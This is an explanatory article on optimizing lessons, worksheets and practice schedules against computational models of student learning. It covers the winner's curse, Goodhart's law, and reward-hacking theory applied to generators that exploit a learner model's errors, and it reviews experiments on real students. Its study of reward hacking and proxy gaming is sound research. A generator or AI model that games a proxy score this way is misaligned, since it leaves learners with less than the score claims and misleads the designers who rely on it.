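# Optimizing artifacts against a model of human learning: how generators exploit its errors, and how to guard against it

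## What does it mean to optimize an artifact against a learner model?

A learner model is a computer program that predicts what a person would learn from a piece of teaching material. Researchers have used such models since the 1960s, mostly to choose a student's next exercise. To optimize an artifact against a learner model, designers use a second program, the generator, to produce the material, and they train it or search through its outputs to increase the learning that the model predicts. An artifact is anything made for people to learn from or understand, such as an explanation, a worksheet, a practice schedule, a tutoring dialogue, a game level or a strategy in a board game.

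### The loop

Optimization is a cycle. The generator produces an artifact, and the learner model processes it by reading a text or working through a set of exercises. The learner model then takes a simulated test, and the predicted gain on that test is the proxy score. Either a training algorithm uses the score to adjust the generator's parameters, or a search uses it to keep the best candidates and has the generator produce more like them.

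He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, ran the search version on algebra worksheets. The generator, the language model GPT-4, wrote for an imagined eighth-grader with the lowest rating on both setting up and solving systems of equations. An older model, GPT-3.5, received the description of the student, the worksheet and a test problem, and returned the probability that the student would solve the problem. The worksheet's score was the average over six problems and three runs. They optimized this predicted test score directly, which ranks worksheets in the same order as the gain because the student and the test were fixed. They then gave GPT-4 up to eight of the best worksheets so far, with their scores, and asked for a better one. The starting worksheet, on the sugar in a brownie recipe, scored 20 out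 of 100. The search produced three new worksheets in each of 19 steps, and one of them scored 87.

In the training version, the generator itself changes. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a chess tutor this way. The tutor comments on a player's recorded mistake, and a simulated player reads the comment and picks a new move. A chess engine rates how much the move improved, and that improvement is the tutor's reward.

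Optimizing against a learner model avoids testing every candidate on real learners, which is slow and raises an ethical problem. The worksheet search needed scores for 57 new worksheets, which required 1,026 predictions. With real classes, each of the 19 steps would have to wait for the test results of the step before, and at two weeks for a lesson and a test the search would take 38 weeks. Training a generator by reinforcement learning, where the program improves by trial and reward, takes thousands of scores or more. Records of real learners also build up slowly. Yang and colleagues estimate that collecting enough data per person takes months to years, and in the collection of English learners' essays they used, the median learner had written three. The ethical problem is that some children would have to learn from the bad worksheets.

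### Open-ended systems and their observers

The same need for a stand-in arises in systems that nobody built as teachers. An open-ended system is one that keeps producing new artifacts with no fixed end point. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the property relative to an observer who watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T from what the observer had seen by time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

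- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer knows at a given time, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict.

Once an observer has learned the statistics of random static on a television, there is nothing left to learn, so the static is no longer novel. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

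Both conditions depend on the observer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended for expert players, who found its moves surprising and improved by studying them. On the same account, the play of such programs eventually becomes too strange for an average player to learn from. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most, partly for usefulness and partly for safety, since people cannot oversee a system whose products they do not understand. So they want such systems to help people keep understanding what they produce.

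No person can study every artifact that a fast system produces. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system to steer it toward what the real observer outside would find novel and learnable, and they expect large pretrained models to do this well. When it judges learnability, a proxy observer is a learner model, and their discussion of memory contains an example of how it could go wrong. Someone reading ever harder encyclopedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, and can't understand the article on the chain rule without remembering the definition of a derivative. A machine with a better memory would keep rating the sequence as learnable long after human readers could no longer follow it.

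### Three families of learner model

Knowledge-state models keep a running estimate of which skills a student has. The best known is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out in its standard form and which Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still count among the most widely used student models. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and has four parameters per skill:

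- L₀, the probability that the student knows the skill before the first exercise;
- T, the probability of passing from unlearned to learned at each exercise;
- G (guess), the probability of a right answer without the skill;
- S (slip), the probability of a wrong answer despite the skill.

Let L be the current probability that the student knows the skill, starting at L₀. After each answer, Bayes' rule first revises it in the light of the evidence:

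L* = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G] after a right answer,

L* = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)] after a wrong one.

Then the model adds the chance that the exercise itself taught the skill:

new L = L* + (1 − L*)T.

The predicted chance of a right answer on the next problem is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G. Researchers fit the four numbers to the records of earlier students. The classical model has no forgetting, though later versions add a parameter for it. Its only inputs are which skill an exercise belongs to and whether the answer was right, so it cannot distinguish a well-written exercise from a badly written one on the same skill. Newer versions replace the equations with neural networks, but Yang and colleagues note that knowledge-tracing models in general have no input for a tutor's explanation.

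Cognitive models of memory and category learning come from experimental psychology and describe how knowledge forms and fades. Richard Atkinson's 1972 model for teaching German vocabulary treats each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. Practice can move a word up a state, and forgetting can move a temporarily learned word back down. The artifact is a practice schedule, and the best schedule leaves the most words permanently learned. Models of category learning describe how people sort new cases into kinds, as a birdwatcher or a radiologist does. One common design stores every labelled example and classifies a new case by its similarity to the stored ones, giving more weight to features that have proved informative. For these models, the artifact is the choice and order of examples. In both kinds of model, a researcher has usually coded each item as a few features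 or numbers, and anything about the lesson that the coding leaves out cannot affect the score.

Language models can simulate students, and their great advantage over the older families of learner model is that they can read the lesson as written. However, they tend to perform better than the students they simulate. He-Yueya and colleagues first had a model answer as a struggling pupil, but after some teaching it often dropped the pupil's limitations and answered the test perfectly. They therefore had GPT-3.5 forecast the pupil's results, as an experienced teacher might, instead of acting the part. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small language model on the records of real learners. On chess positions that were not in its training data, it picked the real player's move 52% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.4 with instructions to imitate the player. After reading a tutor's comment, it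 switched to the right move in 91% of cases. But the right move was the chess engine's choice, the comments came from a language model, and there were no real players' responses to compare, so the 91% measures how readily the simulated player accepts correction. It also covers only a single reply, not what a learner would retain a week later.

### Proxy score, human uptake and proxy error

The proxy score is the learning gain that the learner model reports for an artifact. Human uptake is what real people learn from the same artifact, measured on them. The difference is the proxy error:

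proxy error = proxy score − human uptake,

with both on a common scale, for instance the rise in the share of test questions answered correctly. A positive error means that the model overrates the artifact.

An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose a generator writes sets of three programming exercises, and Bayesian knowledge tracing, with L₀ = 0.30, T = 0.10, G = 0.20 and S = 0.10, scores each set from the answers of students who try it. In one set, the right command is always the one that the tutoring program's progress display has not yet ticked off. A student who notices this gets all three exercises right without learning any programming. The model's estimate that the student knows the skill rises from 0.30 to 0.69, 0.92 and then 0.98. Its predicted test accuracy rises from 0.41 to 0.89, which gives a proxy score of 0.48. On a test without the progress display,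 the student's accuracy is still 0.41, so human uptake is zero and the whole 0.48 is proxy error.

The arithmetic is correct. The error comes mostly from G, which is 0.20 for ordinary exercises but close to 1 for these. With G set to 1, the same three answers raise the estimate only to 0.43, and even that rise comes entirely from T, the assumption that any exercise teaches a little.

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) mentions the shortcut in this example as the kind of rule that students might pick up from a tutor for the programming language Lisp, and it measures the resulting error on people. The tutor gave each student exercises until the model put the probability of knowing every rule at 0.95. For 25 students, the model then predicted scores of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.86 on three tests, and the students actually scored 0.88, 0.81 and 0.81. (If the model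 and the students start from the same baseline, the baseline cancels out, and the gaps of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.05 are proxy errors in the sense above.) Follow-up studies found no support for lack of effort or forgetting as the cause. The better explanation was that some students had learned rules that were good enough to finish the tutor's problems but did not carry over to the test. The model also tended to overrate students more when their grasp of the underlying facts was weaker, with a correlation of −0.63. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) had already reported a hint of this, as students who needed more exercises to reach 0.95 did worse on the quiz afterwards.

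A later study by Corbett and colleagues is closer to the problem of choosing between artifacts. One group of students used the standard version of the tutor, and another used a version with extra feedback on the underlying facts. By the model's estimate, the groups needed almost the same amount of practice to reach mastery, 39.8 problems against 38.7. On the test, the standard group scored 0.86 and the other group 0.96. A designer who compared the versions by how quickly students reached estimated mastery would have seen almost no difference between them and missed the ten-point gap in test scores.

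Nobody had trained those tutors to score well on the model, but the worksheet that scored 87 came from a search for high scores. None of its three problems has a whole-number answer. A pupil who solves the equations correctly gets 6.75 zebras, six and two-thirds VIP seats and ten and two-thirds tulips, and has good reason to suspect a mistake. In a worksheet that scored only 34, three of the four problems have whole-number answers, though one of them requires crows to have four legs. The flaw doesn't prove that the higher-scoring worksheet teaches little, since its hints on setting up equations might still help. He-Yueya and colleagues tested no students, so we don't know how much students would learn from it. They did ask people with a teaching background to compare ten of the worksheets in pairs, and the preferences correlated with the scores. These preferences are better evidence than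 simulation alone, but they are still opinions and don't measure learning.

### Three faults that look alike

An optimized lesson may disappoint because the goal was wrong, the learner model was faulty or the generator was weak, and people often confuse these causes.

Suppose a language app's designers train it to maximize the minutes people spend on it. Even if they measure minutes perfectly, users may learn very little, because the app was trained for engagement rather than learning. A better model of the user would not help. A test that leaves out half of what a teacher cares about has the same problem, since real people's scores on it would leave out the same half.

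A weak generator gets a low proxy score because its worksheets are poor and the learner model rates them as poor. The obvious remedy is more training or a more capable generator, which works as long as the learner model is roughly right.

A faulty learner model can cause failure even if the designers want people to learn and the generator is excellent. The proxy score is high, but people tested afterwards have learned much less than it predicted. Designers cannot detect this from the scores alone, because the scores would look the same if people had learned as predicted. A more capable generator can widen the gap, since selecting for a high score also selects for artifacts that the model overrates.

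## Why does optimization find the learner model's errors?

Write M for an artifact's proxy score, G for its human uptake and e for its proxy error. By definition,

M = G + e.

A high M can come from a large G, a large e or some of each. Training and search use only M, the sum of the two, so a procedure that keeps the artifacts with the highest M selects for large errors as well as good lessons. This happens even if the generator never detects or targets a flaw in the learner model. The highest of several imperfect estimates is, on average, too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

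### The best of n artifacts

Suppose a generator writes n artifacts and a designer keeps the one with the highest score M = G + e, where G is the artifact's true uptake and e is the learner model's error. Assume G and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that an average artifact has an uptake of 0 and uptake is measured in standard deviations. M then has variance 2. Because G and e contribute equally to that variance, an artifact with score M has an expected uptake of M/2 and an expected error of M/2.

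The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score among 100 artifacts is 3.55, of which 1.77 is uptake. With 10,000 artifacts, the expected top score is 5.45, of which 2.72 is uptake. People therefore learn more from the winner of the larger search, but uptake rises by only 0.95 while the score rises by 1.90, and the overstatement of uptake grows from 1.77 to 2.72.

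A more accurate learner model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the variance of e falls to 0.25, the highest-scoring of 100 artifacts has a score of 2.80, but its actual value is 2.24.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small test. The measured gain of the top-scoring candidate out of K exceeds its real gain by (1 − h²)σκ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16). With h² = ½, σ = √2 and K = 100, the formula gives the overstatement of 1.77 calculated earlier.

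They also calculate that a rewrite that lowers real performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages +1.53 standard deviations, so the logged change averages a gain of about half a standard deviation, even though the real change is a loss of one. A lesson writer that accepts every revision with a higher proxy score runs the same risk.

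### When large errors are common

Errors do fairly little harm in the normal case, because extreme ones are so rare. How rare they are depends on the tail of the distribution, the probability of values far above the average. Under a normal distribution with variance 1, an error above 20 is practically impossible even compared with one above 10. Under a power law where the probability of exceeding x falls as, for example, 1/x^2.5, an error above 20 is about a sixth as likely as one above 10. If e has such a tail and G does not, an extremely high score is nearly always due to an extremely large error.

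El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that selecting harder on M can eventually reduce expected uptake. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In their central example, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and e is independent of G with a density that falls as x^(−β), where β is above 3. As a selector keeps a smaller top fraction of candidates by M, expected uptake first rises, then drops back towards 0.5, its value without selection. Among the candidates kept, the correlation between M and G turns negative.

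The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. If such an error exceeds x, it exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average, so the expected overshoot grows with x. To reach a cutoff score m, an artifact with uptake g needs an error of at least m − g. A worse artifact needs a larger error, and when it gets one it overshoots by more. For high cutoffs, the expected score of the survivors with uptake g is

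m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

which falls as g rises. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse artifacts among those that passed.

The result depends on the error having a thicker tail than the goal. When both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among top candidates goes to 1 and strict selection works very well. When the error is exponential and the goal is bounded, uptake levels off. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for any bounded goal with independent error: normal errors let selection approach the best possible value, Laplace (two-sided exponential) errors make uptake plateau, and heavy-tailed errors bring it back to the average.

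Selecting the highest-scoring candidates can backfire even when the score correlates strongly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, when errors follow a power law, selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction falls below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all candidates. For ρ = 0.99, this threshold is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

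Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sorted the possible outcomes by what happens as the cutoff on M rises:

- No Goodhart effect: M and G stay positively correlated above the cutoff, and expected G goes to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but expected G still goes to its maximum.
- Weak: expected G stays below some level short of its maximum.
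- Strong: expected G goes to its minimum.

The example with 10,000 artifacts is benign because uptake keeps rising, even though M predicts G less and less well among the very top scores. The two papers use "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, it means a negative correlation among the top candidates, which includes the case where uptake returns to average. Under the 2025 paper's definitions, that case is weak.

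### When the error depends on the artifact's quality

Selecting on M can do worse than picking at random only if the error e depends on uptake G. If the two are independent, an artifact with higher uptake always has at least as good a chance of passing any cutoff on M, so selection can waste effort but cannot lower expected uptake.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but has a thicker tail where G is lower. Selection then drives expected G to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and gave a milder example, in which large errors accompany small values of G and G falls to its minimum of zero.

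Gui and colleagues show that even normal errors, which lack heavy tails, are enough if their variance is largest for the worst candidates, since the highest scores then come from the candidates with the most erratic scores. In their simulations, selecting by score then did worse than choosing at random. One of the failing proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.83, a measure of how often the better of two candidates gets the higher score. This seems a realistic worry for learner models, because bad lessons can be bad in strange ways, and a model's predictions are probably least reliable for strange lessons.

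Even a proxy that is accurate at both extremes can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a score that has no error for candidates whose quality is more than one standard deviation from the average, and a normal error with standard deviation 2 for the rest. The average error is zero at every quality level. But as selection gets stricter, the winners come from the middling group, so their quality cannot exceed one standard deviation above average. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, the winners' quality would rise without limit. A learner model with this kind of error would score excellent lessons correctly, but under strict selection the lesson with the highest score would still be a middling one.

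Kwa and colleagues also proved general versions of the two independent cases. Expected G returns to its average if e is subexponential and the tail of G is thinner than the tail of e by more than a factor of t^p for some p > 1, where t is the cutoff. Subexponential means that a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one of them. Expected G grows without limit if the tail of e falls faster than any exponential and G has no upper bound.

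Which case applies has to be measured. The available measurements cover reward models, which are programs trained on human judgments to score a language model's answers, but not learner models. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found mostly thin-tailed scores, with one ambiguous result. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors but don't prove them. Other researchers had already found that quality fell when reward models' scores were optimized hard, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the discrepancy. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of task and reward model for declines at the top of the ranking and found few, all in code generation.

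### A rare fault and a large search

A single loophole can do much of the damage of a heavy tail. Keep G and e normal as before, but let one artifact in a thousand trigger a fault in the learner model that adds 10 to its score, whatever its uptake. The expected results for the highest-scoring artifact are:

| Artifacts searched | Score without fault | Uptake without fault | Score with fault | Uptake with fault |
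|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

Among 100 artifacts, there is a 10% chance that at least one triggers the fault. Among 10,000, about ten do, and the search selects one of them. Uptake recovers slightly in the last row because the search can choose the best of those ten, but returning to 1.61 would take more than 50,000 artifacts.

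A designer who tested the winner of a 100-artifact search on people would usually see nothing wrong, and might then run the larger search with some confidence. Gui and colleagues describe this problem more generally. A best-of-n search depends essentially on the top 1/n of the scores, so a fault confined to a smaller fraction is nearly undetectable until n is large enough to reach it. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested. A learner model's average accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution almost half the time, but the model's accuracy there barely affects its average over all artifacts.

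### Structural error

So far, the generator could find an artifact with a large error only by chance. But some errors follow from the model's equations and are the same every time, so a generator can benefit from them without relying on chance.

One such error is the lack of forgetting in Corbett and Anderson's version of Bayesian knowledge tracing. As Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, explain, the model leaves it out because researchers typically use it for practice over short periods. Take a skill with initial knowledge L₀ = 0.1 and learning rate T = 0.2. Before any answers come in, the expected probability that the student will know the skill after five exercises is

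1 − 0.9 × 0.8⁵ = 0.705.

The formula includes the number of exercises but not their timing, so it gives 0.705 both for five exercises in one evening and for one exercise a week for five weeks.

How well people learn depends on how their practice is spaced and ordered. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a robust small to medium benefit in mathematics from spreading practice over several sessions instead of doing it all in one. Khajah and colleagues cite psychological research in which alternating between two skills led to better performance than finishing one before starting the other. Standard knowledge tracing first splits a student's record by skill, so it receives the same input from either order.

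If two schedules score the same, an optimizer might pick the good one by chance, but even a small penalty on the good one makes it choose the other. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.001 from the score each time the student switches topics, because switching takes a moment. With two skills and five exercises each, alternating needs nine switches and finishing one skill first needs only one. Predicted knowledge is 0.705 per skill either way, so the block schedule scores 0.008 higher. It would still score higher with a far smaller penalty. If the score also penalizes spreading practice over several days, the optimal schedule puts all the exercises in one sitting.

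Adding forgetting to the model, the obvious repair, can make the schedule problem worse. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes several models with forgetting, including one with separate rates for the same day and for a new day. Suppose students forget nothing within a day and lose a skill with probability 0.05 each night, and the test comes seven nights after the last exercise. If students do five exercises in one day, the predicted probability that they know the skill is 0.705 at the end of practice and 0.49 at the test. If they do one exercise a day for five days, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.45. The model now predicts better results from cramming, whereas without forgetting it predicted the same results for both schedules.

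In these equations, a night between exercises can only reduce knowledge. Spaced practice does not slow later forgetting, so the model cannot produce the benefit of spacing seen in people. If a designer knew that forgetting was missing and added it in the simplest way, the generator would recommend cramming even with no penalty for switching.

### What more data can fix

Random error is the part of a learner model's error that varies from one sample or run to the next. It arises because researchers fit the model to a limited number of students, or because a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. More data of the same kind shrinks it. Hu and Tang measured this on their self-rewriting language models by comparing the final score on the items used for selection with accuracy on 600 held-out items. The score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 selection items, and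 1 to 5 with 256. Real gains grew with the number of selection items on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics problems.

Training can also average out some random error. If the noise is independent each time an artifact is scored, much of it will cancel over thousands of scores, leaving the repeatable errors. In the worksheet search by He-Yueya and colleagues, more runs of GPT-3.5 would have reduced the variation between runs but would not have corrected a bias that every run shared.

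Error outside the fitted range arises when the generator produces artifacts unlike those in the learner model's data, such as the programming exercises with the give-away progress display. To correct it, researchers need answers to the kind of exercises the generator now writes. Even a million more answers to ordinary exercises would only make the estimate of the ordinary guess rate more precise. Optimization makes this error more likely over time, because training moves the generator away from the material it started with.

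Missing variables are harder to fix. Standard knowledge tracing has no input for the date of an exercise, so it can't learn the value of spacing from any number of student records. Even records from students who spaced their practice would only shift T toward an average over all schedules. The model needs a new input and an equation for its effect, and someone has to know or guess which input to add.

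An error can belong to more than one of these kinds. The exercises with the progress display fall outside the fitted range, and the model also lacks an input that distinguishes them from the others. Refitting the model to a mixture of both types of exercise would raise the guess rate for every exercise on the skill, so the model would overrate the flawed exercises less but underrate the sound ones.

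### Is there a safe proxy?

A designer might accept that the learner model has errors and ask only that they do no harm, so that a higher proxy score never means less learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this requirement precise. Their subject is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here a policy is a generator, described by the probability with which it produces each artifact. Let J_M(π) be the expected proxy score of generator π and J_G(π) its expected human uptake. The proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of generators, if the set contains two generators π and π′ with

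J_M(π) < J_M(π′) and J_G(π) > J_G(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. It can still give the same score to generators that differ in uptake.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this condition is almost impossible to satisfy when the set contains all probabilistic policies. The proxy must either be constant, which makes it useless, or rank every policy exactly as the true goal does. Ranking each artifact correctly is not enough. Suppose worksheets A, B and C produce uptakes of 0, 2 and 3, and the learner model scores them 0, 1 and 3, which is the right order. A generator that always writes B has a score of 1 and an uptake of 2, while one that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. Switching to the second generator raises the score but lowers uptake.

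For a generator that writes one artifact at a time, a useful proxy is unhackable only if M = a + bG for every artifact, where M is the learner model's score, G is the true score, and b is positive. The learner model may be off by a constant or use a different scale, but any other error makes it hackable. This holds even if we consider only generators that already score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

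The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms that matter equally to the owner: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it rates a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, a proxy can omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. A learner model that covers immediate test scores but omits retention, transfer to new problems and misconceptions is unlikely to meet that condition. To check, a designer would need to know the human uptake that the model was supposed to stand in for.

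The theorem shows that a harmful improvement in the proxy exists, but not how likely training is to find it or how much learning would be lost. The definition also counts pairs in which a generator with a very low score happens to teach very well, which optimization would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. Still, the theorem implies that predicting well is not enough to certify a learner model as safe to optimize. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. For a generator of lessons, that means measuring what people learn from its output.

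## Do materials tuned on classical models of learning work on people?

Researchers were optimizing lessons against learner models and testing them on people decades before a language model could simulate a student. In nearly all of these experiments, people wrote the exercises, examples or flashcards beforehand, and a program only chose what came next. The artifact is therefore a schedule, and the generator is an instructional policy, a rule that picks the next activity based on the student's answers so far.

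A 2019 review collected 41 of these studies from 34 papers. Each study had to compare policies on real students in a controlled experiment, with at least one policy derived by optimization from student data. The reviewers excluded policies with hand-set parameters. They started from papers they already knew and followed citations forward and backward, up to December 2018. Most of the studies fitted a learner model first and then computed a policy from it, though a minority learned the policy directly from data.

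In 21 studies, at least one optimized policy did significantly better than every baseline (the other schedules in the comparison) on some outcome, usually a test score or the time to mastery. Four studies found a benefit only for weaker students, four found that the policy beat some baselines but not all, ten found no significant difference, and in one the baseline did better. These categories add up to 40 studies, though one passage in the review gives the total as 36; 21 is a little over half of either. The benefits were often large, with the group averages at least 0.8 standard deviations apart.

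### What the policies had to choose

The reviewers sorted the studies into five clusters by the kind of choice the policy made, and success varied a great deal between them.

| What the policy chose | What the learner model had to predict | Result in people |
|---|---|---|
| The next flashcard | How a student learns and forgets each card | Optimized policies beat baselines in 11 of 14 studies |
| The next example of a concept | How each example changes the student's idea of the concept | Most studies found a benefit over some baselines; two had mixed results |
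| The next topic or problem in a connected subject | How knowing one skill affects learning another | No study beat every baseline |
| The type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem | Which type suits what the student knows now | 4 of 10 studies found a benefit overall, and 4 more only for weaker students |
| Activities that save time or keep students playing | Time per problem, or game levels completed | Both studies improved the measure they optimized |

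The two studies in the last row count as successes, but neither optimized learning. In one, a tutor reduced the time students spent on each problem, which a policy can do by choosing quick problems that teach little. In the other, players of an educational game completed more levels.

The reviewers concluded that optimization worked best where theories of learning constrained it. Psychologists had developed the models behind the flashcard and concept studies, while the models for connected topics came from data alone. The activity-type models also came from data, but earlier research had shown that the order of activities matters, because novices gain more from reading worked examples and more advanced students gain more from solving problems.

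Five clusters are too few to separate the effect of theory from the effects of other factors that vary with it. Psychologists have the best theories for simple tasks because those are easier to study. The flashcard and concept studies also mostly taught material that was new to the students, often in a single laboratory session, so the students started with similar knowledge and learned little from other sources during the study. Only 3 of the 15 classroom studies found a significant benefit overall, compared with 18 of the other 26.

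### Weak baselines and missing failures

An optimized policy can look effective because it was compared with a weak baseline. The reviewers counted 24 studies as finding a benefit, either overall or for weaker students, and 17 of these compared the optimized policy only with a random order or with other optimized policies that had no record of success. Among the studies without such a benefit, 6 (35%) did the same, which implies a total of 17 studies in that group. These figures imply that 17 of the 23 studies with weak baselines found a benefit (74%), compared with 7 of the 18 with stronger baselines (39%).

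Weak baselines therefore probably explain a good part of the count, though not all of it. The comparison is also rough because a random order is sometimes a decent schedule. It spaces flashcards fairly evenly, and if worked examples and problems both help, a random mixture of them should help too. At the other extreme, some researchers included a policy that minimized the predicted benefit to check whether order mattered at all, and beating that policy shows only that it does. Even the flashcard studies, which the reviewers regarded as the best evidence, had not tested their policies against the Leitner system or SuperMemo, two schedulers common in flashcard software.

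Selective publication is harder to assess. If no policy made any difference, an experiment with one comparison would significantly favour the optimized policy about once in 40 times at the usual 5% threshold, so 21 such results would take around 840 experiments. Most studies had more than one chance of success, since any of several policies or outcomes could count, but even with three independent chances per study, 21 successes would take nearly 290 studies. Luck and unpublished failures can't plausibly account for all the successes. They could easily explain why more than half of the studies found a benefit, however, since 20 unpublished studies without one would lower the share from 51% to 34%.

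There is some evidence that such studies exist. One of the 41 was the reviewers' own null result from a fractions tutor, which had stayed unpublished while they doubted it would tell other researchers much. At least 42 other papers optimized a policy but tested it only in simulation or on old data, so nobody knows how many of those policies would have failed with students.

Nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, may work less well than published studies suggest. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that put their average effect at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. The 2019 review made no such correction, so its count of successes is best read as an upper estimate.

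The four studies in which only weaker students benefited also call for caution. Splitting students into groups after finding no overall effect gives researchers more chances to find a significant result. The pattern is still plausible, because weaker students have more to gain.

### Flashcards: a success that depended on forgetting

In a flashcard task, the student sees a foreign word, tries to translate it and then sees the answer. Researchers assume that learning one word neither helps nor hinders learning another, so they can treat a course of 100 words as 100 small problems of the same form, linked only by the student's limited time.

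The earliest policies used the one-element model, which is Bayesian knowledge tracing without slips. In this model, a student who knows a word always translates it correctly, so a wrong answer means the word is unlearned. Suppose each presentation teaches an unlearned word with probability 0.2, and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.25. After a mistake and its correction, the student knows the word with probability 0.2. One right answer raises this to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.89. The next presentation therefore helps most if it is used on the word with the shortest current run of right answers. Karush and Dear proved in 1967 that always choosing this word is optimal if all words are equally hard, whatever the two probabilities are.

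The proof is sound, but the one-element model does not include forgetting, so like standard knowledge tracing it predicts no benefit from spacing. Two studies that relied on this model, from 1967 and 2001, found no significant difference between policies. In a third study, Laubsch (1969), the one-element policy did not significantly beat a random order, but a policy from another model did.

The other model, the random-trial increment model, has no forgetting either, but it allows a student to partly learn a word, and each presentation has some chance of adding to that knowledge. In the simplest version, where every presentation adds something, the best policy is to cycle through all the words, which also spreads out the repetitions of each one. So Laubsch's better policy may have worked because it happened to space out the repetitions, a benefit missing from its learner model.

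Atkinson's 1972 model represented forgetting directly by distinguishing temporarily learned words from permanently learned ones. Calculating the best policy over a whole course was too hard, so at each step Atkinson chose the word most likely to become permanently learned on its next presentation. On a delayed test, students with this schedule scored 108% higher than students who saw words in random order, while students who chose their own words scored 53% higher than the random group. The optimized schedule therefore produced scores about 36% higher than self-selection.

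The students' own choices were clearly better than chance, so this result is hard to dismiss as a win over a weak baseline. Atkinson's model also avoids a problem described earlier, where adding a constant rate of forgetting to knowledge tracing made cramming look best. It can reproduce a benefit of spacing because it separates words a student will retain from words the student won't.

Later models described forgetting in more detail, and in some experiments policies based on them beat those based on Atkinson's model. Mettler and colleagues (2011) used a model that accounts for how quickly the student answers. Although its parameters had not been fitted to data, its policy beat one based on a fitted Atkinson-type model. This is the only case in the review where a "baseline" beat an optimized policy. At least in that experiment, using the right equations mattered more than fitting the parameters.

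### Connected topics: where no policy won

Topics in school mathematics build on each other, whereas flashcards can be treated as independent items. A student who doesn't understand equivalent fractions, for example, will struggle to add fractions. A teaching policy for mathematics therefore has to decide when to move on, what to teach next and when to return to a missed prerequisite. The studies of such policies found only mixed results or no significant differences.

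Part of the difficulty is the number of learning rates to estimate. A model of 20 independent skills, each either known or unknown, needs 20 learning rates. If each skill can affect every other, there are 2²⁰ possible states of knowledge, or about a million, and hardly any two students will pass through the same ones. Researchers therefore let each skill depend on only a few others. With three prerequisites per skill, the model still needs a learning rate for each skill under each of the eight combinations of known and unknown prerequisites, or 160 in all, and more if different activities teach at different rates. An optimizer that compares these estimates will tend to favour whichever happen to be too high.

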